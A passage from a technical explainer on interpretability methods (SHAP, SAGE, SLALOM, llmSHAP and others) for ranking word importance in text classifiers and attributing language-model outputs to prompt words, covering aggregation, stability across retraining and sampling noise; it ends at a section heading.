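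The tests delete different words, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Mor and colleagues delete the same 20 words from every text. If "mouths" leads the list but occurs in one review out of thousands, deleting it hardly changes the average result. Van der Linden and colleagues delete from each text whichever of its own words ranks highest in the dataset-wide list. A rare word at the top doesn't worsen their result, because deletion starts with a lower-ranked word in all the other texts. But ranking "the" highly worsens it a lot, because the first deletion is then wasted on "the" in almost every text.

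A short list for a report or bar chart is closer to what Mor and colleagues tested, so it should favour words that matter in many texts. The other test is more relevant if the aim is to give every word in the vocabulary a sensible score. The studies also used different explanation methods and classifiers, so the choice of test may not explain the whole difference.

Van der Linden and colleagues spell out the assumptions behind each way of combining scores. Summing assumes that frequent words have more influence, and averaging assumes that a word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. Both assume that an attribution of a given size means the same in every text. That is doubtful, because the size also depends on how many words share the credit and on the prediction itself. *NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) addresses this by weighting each attribution by its share of the total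 in its own explanation. On images of handwritten digits, people preferred the results to LIME's by 939 votes to 438, but the study did not include text.

For the newsgroup posts, a third method beat the average. It multiplies LIME's original score by a weight that depends on how evenly a word's importance is spread over the topics. If p_c is the share of the word's importance that comes from texts assigned to topic c, the weight is

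$$1-\frac{H-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}},\qquad H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

H is the entropy of a word's importance across topics. It is 0 if all the importance comes from one topic and highest if the importance is spread evenly. H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest values of H for any word. A word that matters only in posts about hockey keeps its full score, while "the" loses nearly all of its.

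The weight is useful for finding words that identify a topic, but it could hide important words in sentiment analysis. The word "but" can move the output strongly in both positive and negative reviews. Its importance would then be spread evenly over the two labels, and its weight would be close to 0.

SHAP itself took part in a later test of this kind. Dvořáčková, Joachimiak and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity*, trained a classifier to predict from a paper's abstract whether other researchers would cite it often. The papers all concerned coronaviruses. The test removed up to ten words in order of their dataset-wide rank and measured the area under the curve of falling probabilities, where higher is better:

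| Ranking | Area |
|---|---|
| SMER | 0.50 |
| LIME, average | 0.48 |
| SHAP, mean of absolute values | 0.33 |
| Decision tree imitating the classifier | 0.27 |
| LIME, root of the sum | 0.26 |
| Random words | 0 |

Dvořáčková and colleagues propose SMER, which scores each word by giving the classifier that word alone. The method suits this classifier, which averages numerical representations of the words, so an abstract's log-odds are exactly the average of its words' log-odds. This does not hold for a model such as BERT, which processes words in context.

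The average again beat the sum for LIME, by a wide margin. SHAP's lower score is harder to interpret because abstracts are long, and SHAP's default limit on model calls would have left many phrases unsplit. LIME scored only the 15 most influential words in each abstract, and its average leaves out the occurrences it didn't select. A test on one classifier and one collection of papers can't show that LIME generally ranks words better than SHAP.

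### Words that move the output without improving it

None of these rankings takes the correct labels into account. SAGE, the single Shapley game for a whole dataset mentioned earlier, does. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a coalition of features S as:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\big]$$

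Y is the correct label and ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from the label. f_S is the model's average output when only the features in S are known, and f_∅ is its average output when none are. The value of a coalition is the amount by which knowing its features reduces the average loss.

An invented example shows how this can differ from a ranking by attributions. Suppose that every review contains either "superb" or "awful", and that half of each kind also contain "sequel". Reviews with "superb" are always positive and those with "awful" always negative, so "sequel" carries no information about the label. The classifier nevertheless treats it as a bad sign:

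| Review | Correct label | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 0.9 |
| superb, sequel | 1 | 0.6 |
| awful | 0 | 0.4 |
| awful, sequel | 0 | 0.1 |

The average output is 0.5. Knowing whether a review says "superb" or "awful" moves the output up or down by 0.25, and knowing whether it mentions a sequel moves it by 0.15. The two effects add up, so the mean absolute attributions are 0.25 and 0.15. By that measure, "sequel" looks more than half as important as the words of praise and criticism.

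With the squared error as the loss, SAGE gives a different picture:

| What the model knows | Average loss | Value |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.2500 | 0 |
| "superb" or "awful" | 0.0625 | 0.1875 |
| whether "sequel" occurs | 0.2725 | −0.0225 |
| both | 0.0850 | 0.1650 |

Giving the model the "sequel" feature increases the loss by 0.0225, whether it is added before or after the other feature. Its SAGE value is therefore −0.0225. The other feature's value is 0.1875, and the two add up to the model's total predictive power of 0.165. The classifier labels all four kinds of review correctly with or without "sequel", so the word doesn't improve its accuracy either.

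Testing every coalition on a whole dataset would take too long, so Covert and colleagues estimate the values by sampling. They pick a random example, reveal its features in a random order and credit each feature with the fall in loss it causes. Explaining each example separately and averaging the results took between 100 and 10,000 times as many model evaluations to reach the same values.

On five datasets, the sum of the SAGE values for a set of features was among the best predictors of how well a new model would do with only those features. SAGE values can also reveal faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank's marketing records, its SAGE value fell sharply. However, the experiments did not compare SAGE with the usual ranking by mean absolute SHAP value, and none of them used text.

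SAGE is poorly suited to text because it requires the same features in every example. Giving each word in the vocabulary its own column would create tens of thousands of features and discard word order. It is more practical to compute local explanations and average them. Because Shapley values are additive, a feature's SAGE value equals the average of its Shapley values for the loss on individual examples. With the logarithmic loss that most classifiers train on, the quantity to explain is the logarithm of the probability of the correct label.

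SHAP can do this for labelled reviews, and a user can then combine the scores by word as before. A positive mean would indicate that a word usually improves the classifier's predictions, and a negative mean would indicate that the word usually makes them worse. In the science-fiction review, "good" would almost certainly get a negative score, because it raised the probability of the wrong label.

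Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, object that SAGE can give importance to a feature that plays no part in the outcome. In their example, the outcome depends on only one of two features whose correlation is 0.6, but SAGE gives both a score above zero. They propose that a feature should get zero exactly when it adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

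This is a good rule for a scientist looking for causes, but it can be misleading for words. Words of praise tend to appear together, so a review with "superb" often has "loved" and "wonderful" as well. Each word may then add little to the others, and all three could score close to zero even if the classifier depends heavily on such words as a group. Covert and colleagues make a similar point against measures that remove one feature at a time.

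The sampling method that Covert and colleagues actually use also partly avoids the objection, because it fills in hidden features without regard to the visible ones, so a feature that the model ignores always gets exactly zero.

### Whether a low-ranked feature can be dropped

Many researchers use the bottom of a SHAP ranking to decide which features to remove. This assumes that a feature with a small average attribution has little influence on the model, which isn't always true.

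An attribution measures the distance from a baseline, so a feature that can change the output a lot may still have attributions close to zero. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) illustrates the distinction with a student's average grade, weighted by course credits. If a course carries half of the credits but every student gets about the same grade in it, its attributions are all close to zero, even though a different grade in that course would change the average a lot.

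Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, prove something stronger. A feature's attribution can be exactly zero for every example in a dataset even though the model needs that feature to tell those examples apart. Their example is a function on a ring of points, but a smaller one shows the same effect. Suppose that a dataset contains four kinds of row, all equally common:

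| A | B | Model's output | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows differ only in A, so the model must be using A to separate them, yet A gets no credit in any row.

This happens because SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that the dataset doesn't contain. For tables, SHAP usually fills in a hidden feature with values from other rows, which can produce a row with A = 1 and B = 1. Suppose that whenever B is 1 or −1, the model returns −3 for A = 1, +3 for A = −1 and 0 for A = 0. In the top row, revealing A before B lowers the average output from 0 to −1, because the model returns −3 for half of the filled-in values of B and +1 for the other half. Revealing A after B raises the output from 0 to +1, so the two contributions cancel out.

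The remedy is to include the missing combinations when averaging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of the table independently, then compute SHAP values on the shuffled rows and average their absolute values. In the example, a quarter of the shuffled rows have non-zero values for both features, and A's attribution in those rows is −2 or +2. Its mean absolute attribution rises from 0 to 0.5, so A would not be dropped as unimportant.

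For a model with d features and outputs between 0 and 1, they prove that a mean absolute attribution of at most ε on the shuffled data guarantees a function g that ignores the feature and stays close to the model f:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(X)-g(X))^2\big]<d^2\varepsilon$$

A similar guarantee, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP's estimates even if they aren't close to the true SHAP values.

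The guarantee limits the expected squared difference, which is averaged over the shuffled data, so the difference on real rows could be larger if they make up only a small part of the shuffled combinations. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of features grows. With ε = 0.0001, it is 0.01 for 10 features and 1 for 100 features. A bound of 1 is uninformative because two numbers from 0 to 1 can never have a squared difference above 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues aim to make a common practice safer, and they say that better methods exist for choosing which features to remove.

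The guarantee is almost useless for words. With one column for each of 10,000 words, ε would have to be below 0.00000001 for the bound to be informative. SHAP's text explanations also have no fixed columns to shuffle, and they replace hidden words with a mask token instead of values from other texts.

A simpler and more direct way to check whether a classifier needs a low-ranked word is to delete the word from every text that contains it, run the classifier again and compare the predictions. This takes one extra model call per text, compared with up to 500 for a SHAP explanation. Checking whether many words can be dropped requires deleting them all together, because if some of them can substitute for one another, deleting only one may have little effect on the predictions.

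## Whether token scores are stable enough to rank

Deleting words tests whether a ranking fits the classifier it came from, but not whether retraining the classifier would produce the same ranking. Because training involves random choices, two classifiers trained on the same reviews can make the same predictions while SHAP ranks different words highest. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) measured how much the top words change and whether scores for whole sentences are more stable.

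### Same predictions, different top words

They trained BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on three tasks: classifying IMDB reviews, sorting medical abstracts into five kinds of condition, and detecting Wikipedia articles with a promotional tone. For each task and model, they trained two classifiers that differed only in their random initial parameters. The two gave the same label to at least 96% of the IMDB reviews and Wikipedia articles, and to 80–91% of the medical abstracts.

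They scored tokens with KernelSHAP and with Integrated Gradients, which changes the input gradually from a blank text to the real one and adds up each token's effect along the way. They scored each sentence by adding up the scores of its tokens. With SHAP only, they also scored sentences by hiding or showing whole sentences, so that each sentence was one player.

To compare two explanations of a text, they took the top quarter of tokens or sentences from each, here called A and B, and computed the overlap:

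$$J=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If two sets of 20 tokens share 10, the overlap is 10/30, or 33%. Two random sets of tokens would overlap by about 14% on average.

With BERT on IMDB, the two classifiers had exactly the same top sentences in 53% of reviews and never exactly the same top tokens. An exact match is much harder for tokens, since a review has about ten sentences but over 200 words. The median difference in overlap is a fairer comparison. This table gives it for SHAP in percentage points, with positive numbers where sentences agreed better:

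| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | DistilRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | +20 | +5 | +14 | +22 |
| Medical | +15 | +11 | +9 | +17 |
| Wikipedia | −25 | −19 | −25 | −4 |

Another test compared a trained classifier with an untrained one, whose top layers had random weights. Lower overlap is better here, because high overlap suggests that the scores don't reflect what the classifier learned from the task. Both tests come from *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers. Sentences overlapped less than tokens in 10 of 12 cases, but chance explains some of the difference. The medical abstracts average eight sentences, so the top quarter is two sentences, and two randomly chosen pairs share no sentence 54% of the time. Chance would therefore give a median overlap of 0 for sentences and about 14% for tokens. On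 the two datasets with short texts, the advantage of sentences was never more than 17 points.

Zafar and colleagues also ran KernelSHAP ten times on the same classifier and text. On IMDB, the overlap between runs was typically 62 to 67 percentage points higher for sentences than for tokens. Overlap can't exceed 100%, so the token overlap was 38% or less in at least half of the reviews. At 38%, two runs share only about 55% of their top tokens. Some of the disagreement between separately trained classifiers therefore probably comes from KernelSHAP's sampling. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026), a mostly qualitative comparison, also found that KernelSHAP's scores varied noticeably between runs and that Integrated Gradients was steadier.

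### What sentence scores gain and lose

Scoring sentences instead of tokens increases the overlap between runs mostly because there are fewer players. KernelSHAP had a budget of 2,048 coalitions plus two per player. Ten sentences form only 1,024 coalitions, so the budget could cover nearly all of them, but it covers a tiny fraction of the coalitions of 200 tokens. When Zafar and colleagues instead scored each sentence by adding up its token scores, the gain disappeared, and on IMDB the overlap between runs was 0 to 5 points lower for sentences than for tokens.

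Adding up token scores raised agreement between separately trained classifiers by 10 to 17 points on IMDB for three of the four models, probably because retraining moves credit between neighbouring words. For example, if one classifier gives "not" −3 and "good" +1, and another gives each word −1, the words rank differently but the phrase scores −2 in both.

Sentence scores are less precise, however. Zafar and colleagues removed the top-ranked parts of each text until the prediction changed. For BERT on IMDB, they had to remove 15% of the text when using token scores and 61% when using sentence scores. The bigger problem for a dataset-wide ranking is that most sentences occur only once, so their scores can't be averaged across reviews, whereas a word like "good" may occur in thousands of them.

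Sentences might still suit people reading a single explanation. Zafar and colleagues paid online annotators to label 50 texts each, with no highlights, with the top words highlighted or with the top sentences highlighted:

| Highlights | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Wikipedia | Average time, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 87% | 62% | 38 minutes |
| words | 80% | 61% | 52 minutes |
| sentences | 84% | 65% | 34 minutes |

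On film reviews, people did best with no highlights. Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences work significantly better than words, but the differences in accuracy (p = 0.03 and 0.10) do not meet their own significance threshold of 0.017. They also treat about 2,000 annotations per dataset as independent in their tests, although these came from only about 40 completed surveys.

### Retraining newer classifiers

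Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, tested the Partition explainer. They trained DeBERTa-v3-large, a more recent relative of BERT, on about 42,000 school test questions to predict from a question's wording whether it would favour girls or boys of equal ability. Two models trained with different random seeds each explained 33% of the variance, but the correlation between their token scores was only 0.66. The correlation was 0.60 for a second pair, which predicted categories instead of a continuous measure. The Partition explainer does no random sampling, so this variation comes from training.

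Averaging over several models helps. If the scores from two models have a correlation of r, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over k models:

$$\rho_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If scores from different models correlate at r = 0.60, averaging two models gives a reliability of 0.75, and reaching 0.90 would take six. Maeda and Lu averaged two models to build their word lists, but the lists still contained words such as "a", "for" and "is", which they thought looked spurious. In another comparison, between Native American and white students, the models explained only 4% of the variance and the scores had a reliability of 0.21, so a word list would be mostly noise.

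The stability of token scores also depends on the task. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained 200 classifiers per task and explained them with layer-wise relevance propagation. The scores were almost identical across classifiers in an artificial task where every text in one class contained "John" and every text in the other contained "James". When a random word replaced "James", the typical correlation between one classifier's scores and the average of the others fell to about 0.7 for that class.

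No word in those texts identified the class, so a correlation of 0.7 is surprisingly high. The classifiers tended to put more weight on words at the beginning and end of a sentence. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a word matters. On real texts, scores were more stable for distinguishing astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for distinguishing news from opinion, probably because the two sciences have more distinctive vocabularies.

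Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one. A ranking of all the features that accurately reflects each model must then change from model to model. Across 50 models trained on breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of cases. Words of praise that tend to occur together could also swap places.

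Their evidence for text is more limited. Across five DistilBERT classifiers trained on SST-2, 14.5% of neighbouring token pairs had an unstable order, including "not" and "bad". But they ranked the tokens by attention weights, not SHAP values, and describe the result as preliminary.

Scores also depend on the explanation method. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The disagreement can persist in dataset-wide rankings. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) examines models for detecting signs of dementia in transcripts of people describing a picture. Of the top 20 tokens under Integrated Gradients, only 11 had the same direction under the Partition explainer, close to the 10 expected by chance. The two methods still highlighted the same broad categories, such as discourse markers, so conclusions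 about categories may be safer than those about individual words.

### Changing the features

A ranking can also depend on how the features are defined. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, changed how tables of census data represent age and race. One of their models predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For one person, age was the most important feature when SHAP received the exact age, but the fifth most important when it received one of 12 age ranges. Across the dataset, age moved by as many as 20 places, and where it had ranked first, it often fell by three to five. They trained a new model for each set of ranges to get these dataset-wide figures, so the model's behaviour may have changed too.

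In a second experiment, the researchers kept the model fixed and used an optimization algorithm to find age ranges that made age look unimportant. The algorithm lowered age's average rank, and at least 88% of the explanations still added up to the model's original prediction. On a health-insurance dataset, merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero. A company could use groupings like these to hide discrimination from an auditor.

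However, age ranges and merged categories discard information, so this only partly tests the effect of encoding the same facts differently. An explainer that receives only "under 50" can't attribute anything to the difference between 30 and 40. Their example of replacing one smoking column with two, `smoker=yes` and `smoker=no`, is a cleaner test because the information stays the same. The two columns are separate players in the Shapley calculation, so one may look important while the other doesn't.

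A tokenizer does something similar when it splits one word into three pieces. *The Query Channel* (2026) argues that finer splitting also makes token scores harder to recover, because more tokens form more coalitions while the number of model calls stays the same. Nobody seems to have directly tested how a SHAP ranking changes when the same texts are tokenized differently. In the closest test, Delaunay found influential parts of a text about equally well with words and with word pieces. A fuller test would be difficult because a classifier can only read the tokens it was trained on. Changing the tokenizer therefore requires training a new classifier, and the retraining could also change the ranking.

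### One number for words that modify one another

A more basic objection is that one additive score per token cannot describe a transformer, and better estimates or more models would not answer it. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, base this objection on how attention works. A transformer combines the tokens' vectors as a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. If a text is only the word "perfect" repeated, the vectors are identical, so their average is the same however many copies there are. An additive model gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, so its output must change with every copy.

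Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer can't be an additive model, except in trivial cases. The proof leaves out information about word position, which real models have. But when they trained ordinary transformers on artificial data that followed an additive rule, the output still hardly changed when "perfect" was repeated.

Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each token two numbers, a value v and an importance s. The log-odds for a text are

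$$F=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose "great" has a value of +3 and "film" a value of 0, and "great" gets three times the weight. "Great" alone scores +3, "great film" scores +2.25 and "great great film" scores about +2.57. "Film" lowers the score despite its value of 0 because the score is a weighted average. When Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from real texts, SLALOM predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best method.

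The proof doesn't make Shapley values wrong, because they divide up an output without assuming that the model is additive. In "great film", with 0 for the empty text, "great" gets +2.625 and "film" gets −0.375, which add up to +2.25. But "film" won't necessarily lower the score of every other text by 0.375. SHAP can still be good at finding influential words. In the same paper's deletion test on IMDB, it tied with the best version of SLALOM.

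The objection is more serious for a dataset-wide ranking, which averages a word's scores over texts in which other words modify it differently. SLALOM doesn't fully solve this either. Its output is a weighted average of the tokens' values, so it lies between the lowest and the highest of them. If "not" has a value of −1 and "good" a value of +3, no weights can give "not good" a score of −2.

### Interaction scores

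Interaction scores handle negation by giving each pair of words a score of its own. For tokens i and j in a text of M tokens, the Shapley interaction index is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\Big)$$

The interaction effect between "not" and "good" in "not good film" is −4. The shapiq example uses k-SII, which subtracts half of this effect from each word's Shapley value, leaving −1 for "not" and +3 for "good". These scores show that the classifier treats "good" as praise and that combining it with "not" reverses this, but they don't show which word modifies the other.

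The number of pairs grows quickly with text length, from 15 in the six-word sentence in the shapiq example to 8,001 in the 127-token science-fiction review. Pairs also recur less often than single words, so a dataset-wide ranking of pairs would be based on fewer occurrences of each. Interaction scores are therefore more useful for examining a few words whose scores change sign, such as "but".

### Checking a ranking

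A word ranking can vary because the attributions are imprecise, because training could have produced a different classifier, or because the dataset is only a sample of texts.

Repeating the calculation with the same classifier and texts shows whether the attributions are stable. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this with tables of data about loan applicants and other people, drawing new values for the hidden features in each run. For one neural network that predicts credit problems, the top feature differed in 43% of comparisons between runs. The usual measure of distance between two lists of scores did not detect this instability, so it is better to compare ranks, for example by counting how many of the top 20 words two runs share.

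Consistent results can still be inaccurate. In the same study, a shortcut that condensed the reference data gave steadier scores, but on the credit data these scores were roughly three to eight times further from the full-data results than scores from random samples were. The Partition explainer has a similar problem, because in every run it leaves the same phrases unsplit and divides each phrase's score equally among its tokens. A better check is to raise `max_evals` from 500 to 5,000 on a few hundred texts and see which words leave the top 20. Changing the mask is a different kind of check, because it changes the quantity that SHAP estimates.

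To check the effect of training, train at least five classifiers with different seeds and explain the same texts with each. Caraker and colleagues suggest a test for any two features. Let D be the difference between their importance scores in one model, and m the number of models:

$$Z=\frac{\bar D}{s_D/\sqrt m}$$

Here D̄ is the mean difference and s_D its standard deviation. They treat the order as unstable if Z is between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose the score for "superb" minus the score for "but" is 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.3 in five classifiers. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.2, so Z is 2.24. The order passes the test even though one of the five classifiers reverses it. For five models, the t distribution gives a stricter threshold of 2.78, which this pair would not reach. Z also grows with the number of models, so it can be large even when individual models often disagree.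 Reporting the share of models that reverse the order therefore helps too.

Variation between classifiers isn't always an error. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2024) found in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* that explanations varied among similarly accurate classifiers of French news, and they note that different algorithms can reach the same answer. Someone auditing one classifier already in use needs only that classifier's scores, but anyone who wants to say which words mark biased news in general needs to know whether the ranking holds after retraining.

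Resampling the reviews shows how much the word scores and ranks depend on which texts were sampled. Each resample draws N reviews at random with replacement from the N explained reviews, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Every word's score and rank are then recomputed, and the process is repeated 1,000 times. The middle 95% of a word's results gives an interval for its score or rank. This needs no new model calls because the attributions already exist. The resamples should draw whole reviews instead of single word occurrences, since scores within a review depend on one another.

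In the invented scores for "but", the word has 12 occurrences at +0.8 and 8 at −1.2. If each occurrence is in a different review, the interval would be about 0.87 to 1.05 for the word's mean absolute value of 0.96, and about −0.43 to +0.43 for its signed mean of 0. The data would establish the word's strength fairly well, but not its average direction.

Bootstrap intervals are unreliable for rare words. If a word occurs only once, every resample that includes it gives the same mean, so the interval has zero width and the score looks certain. In a large dataset, about 37% of resamples would also leave the word out. A chart with intervals therefore still needs each word's count beside its bar.

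Resampling also can't show how the ranking would change for a different kind of review. For reviews of the same kind, an even simpler check is to split them in half, rank the words in each half separately, and count how many words appear in both top 20s.

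## Scoring the words of a prompt to a large language model

A sentiment classifier scores the same labels for any text, so SHAP can always divide a label's score among the words. A large language model instead writes an answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. The Mindful Modeler blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* treats each step as classification with a very large number of classes, about 200,000 for GPT-5. In the post's example, the most likely token after "Is this the Krusty Krab?" is "No", with a probability of 36% (a log-probability of −1.02).

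Explaining a single output token is straightforward, and SyntaxShap does this for the next token of a sentence. Explaining a whole answer is harder because the model may write something different when part of the prompt is missing, so the user first has to decide what to measure.

### Choosing a value function

| Explained output | Value of a coalition | What the model has to return |
|---|---|---|
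| A fixed answer | Log-probability of that answer | Token probabilities |
| Each token of a fixed answer | Log-probability or log-odds of that token, given the answer so far | Token probabilities |
| Whatever the model writes | Similarity between the new answer and the original one | Text |
| A grade or rating | 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a number that the model writes | Text |

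For a fixed answer r with T tokens, the value function is

$$v(S)=\log P(r\mid x_S)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(r_t\mid x_S,\,r_1,\dots,r_{t-1})$$

where x_S is the prompt with only the tokens in S visible. The model writes nothing new here. The software supplies the answer token by token and reads off the probability of each one. Because Shapley values are additive, a prompt word's scores for the separate answer tokens add up to its score for the whole answer. This works for log-probabilities only. SHAP's class for this task, `TeacherForcing`, returns log-odds, and the log-odds of the tokens don't add up to the log-odds of the answer.

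The user can make up the fixed answer. SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* puts different nationalities into "I know many people who are [target]." and measures how each word affects the likelihood of "vodka" in the reply "They love their vodka!"

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from the probability of a given response. It scores a prompt token by how much its presence raises that probability, compared with letting any token in the vocabulary take its place. Because it varies one position at a time, it can miss the importance of words that provide the same information.

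Similarity works with any model that returns text, but it is cruder. A positive score means only that a word helps keep the answer close to the original. The score also depends on the program used to measure similarity, which may rate two diagnoses as very similar when they differ only in the name of the disease.

### Scores for a translation and a summary

SHAP's *Machine Translation Explanations* explains the Spanish translation of a sentence that begins "Transformers have rapidly become the model of choice for NLP problems". The English sentence has 20 tokens and the translation has 28, which gives a table of 560 scores in log-odds. "Rapidly" gets +12.239 for "rápidamente", +0.861 for "convertido" ("become") and −1.286 for "han" ("have"). Its 28 scores add up to about +11.2, nearly all of it from "rápidamente".

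Each score also depends on the translation so far. The Spanish for "transformers" is two tokens, "transformador" and the plural ending "es". Although the English word is plural, no English token scores above 0.17 in absolute value for "es". By then the model has already received "Los transformador", and the plural article "Los" makes the ending nearly certain. The English plural has its effect two tokens earlier, where "ers" scores +5.114 for "Los".

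SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation* examines the token "New" in a news article summary that begins "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman Gareth Davies". The token's log-odds rise from −6.114 (a probability of 0.2%) with the article hidden to −1.220 (23%) with the full article. The largest contribution, +1.057, comes from the article's words "succeeding deposed David Pickering following governing body elections", which are a sensible reason to call the chairman new.

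The example then repeats the explanation as if the summarizer returned only text. A second model, here the same summarizer used again, approximates the log-odds. The output for the full article is now −3.195 instead of −1.220. This run also uses a different masker, but that can't explain the gap because nothing in the full article is masked. The top passage is now one about two players who joined a Paris club, with +0.332, compared with a total of +0.014 in the direct calculation. Several other passages change sign, which may be due to either the approximation or the masker.

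### What closed models withhold

Many people use models that they can reach only through a company's servers, which may not return log-probabilities. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude return none, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the most likely tokens.

Without probabilities, the scores are rougher. Suppose a model always gives the more likely of "Yes" and "No". If hiding a word lowers the probability of "No" from 0.9 to 0.6, the answer stays the same and the software records no effect, but if hiding another word lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer flips and the software records a complete change. A word can therefore have a large effect on the model's probabilities and still get a score of 0.

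*A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner, 2026) suggests estimating the missing probability by asking the same question many times. This requires a setting that lets the answers vary. With 100 answers per coalition, an explanation with 500 coalitions takes 50,000 calls, and the standard error can still be 5 percentage points.

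If the user sees only a list of the most likely tokens, masking can push the explained token off the list. The user then knows only that its probability is lower than that of the last token listed, and has to guess a value. A guess of 0.001 gives a log-probability of −6.9, and a guess of 0.000001 gives −13.8. Both guesses are consistent with the list, but the choice between them can change the scores considerably.

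### llmSHAP and random answers

Language models usually choose their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. But the Shapley formula assumes that each coalition has one value. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) shows which Shapley axioms still hold when that value varies.

Suppose a prompt lists two symptoms, fever and cough, and asks for a diagnosis. The value of a coalition of symptoms is the similarity between the model's answer when the prompt lists only those symptoms and its original answer. The value is 0.2 with no symptoms, 0.5 with only cough and 1 with both. With only fever, the answer sometimes scores 0.6 and sometimes 0.8.

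The formula uses the fever-only value twice, once to see what fever adds to an empty list and once to see what cough adds to fever. If the software asks the model again each time, the two values can differ:

| Fever-only value | Fever | Cough | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 the first time, 0.8 the second | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.6 stored and reused | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 stored and reused | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

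The scores should add up to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, but they do so only when the software stores the answer for each coalition and reuses it. Even then, the split between fever and cough depends on which answer it happened to store. Naudot and colleagues warn that stored answers can make the model look more predictable than it is.

Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise, but it doesn't restore exact efficiency if the software draws new answers each time it needs the same coalition. Storing and reusing each coalition's average would solve both problems but would require more calls.

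Naudot and colleagues also examine two shortcuts. One leaves out a single word at a time. The other slides a window along the prompt and computes Shapley values for the words inside it, while all the words outside stay visible. Each word's score is its average over the windows that contain it. With a two-word window on "not good film", "not" gets −3, "good" gets 0 (the average of +1 and −1), and "film" gets 0. These scores add up to −3, but the classifier's output is −2.

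| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Dummy | Model calls for 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer each time | no | yes | yes | 10,240 |
| Stored answers | yes | yes | yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 words | no | no | yes | 64 |
| One word left out at a time | no | yes | yes | 11 |

The call counts follow from the paper's formulas, except that the last count includes the full prompt as well as ten shortened ones. The paper's proof for the sliding window mistakenly gives the four players in its example ½, ½, ¼ and 0, which are calculated with the players outside the window hidden. The method requires those players to stay visible, which gives 1, 1, ¾ and ½. Both sets of values violate efficiency and symmetry, so the proof's conclusion holds.

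The "yes" entries for symmetry and the dummy property are weaker guarantees than they seem, because Naudot and colleagues state both properties as conditions on the recorded values. Under the dummy property, a word gets 0 if adding it never changes a recorded value. But when the model's answers are random, adding a word that the model ignores will usually change some recorded values by chance. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the prompts with and without the word are separate coalitions whose answers are drawn separately.

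The experiment used gpt-4.1-mini and lists of symptoms from a public dataset. Each symptom was one feature, and a small language model measured the similarity of the answers. Naudot and colleagues used the scores computed with new answers each time as the standard. As the number of symptoms changed, scores computed with stored answers agreed with this standard most consistently. Leaving out one symptom at a time gave the least consistent agreement, and a window of three fell in between. From four to ten symptoms, the running time grew exponentially for the two full calculations and roughly linearly for the shortcuts. Naudot and colleagues conclude that a small window can be a good trade-off, because agreement doesn't fall in proportion to the window's size.

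That seems reasonable for short lists, but the standard method's results vary randomly between runs. Comparing two runs of it would have shown how much disagreement comes from chance alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much accuracy the shortcuts lose.

### TextGenSHAP and long documents

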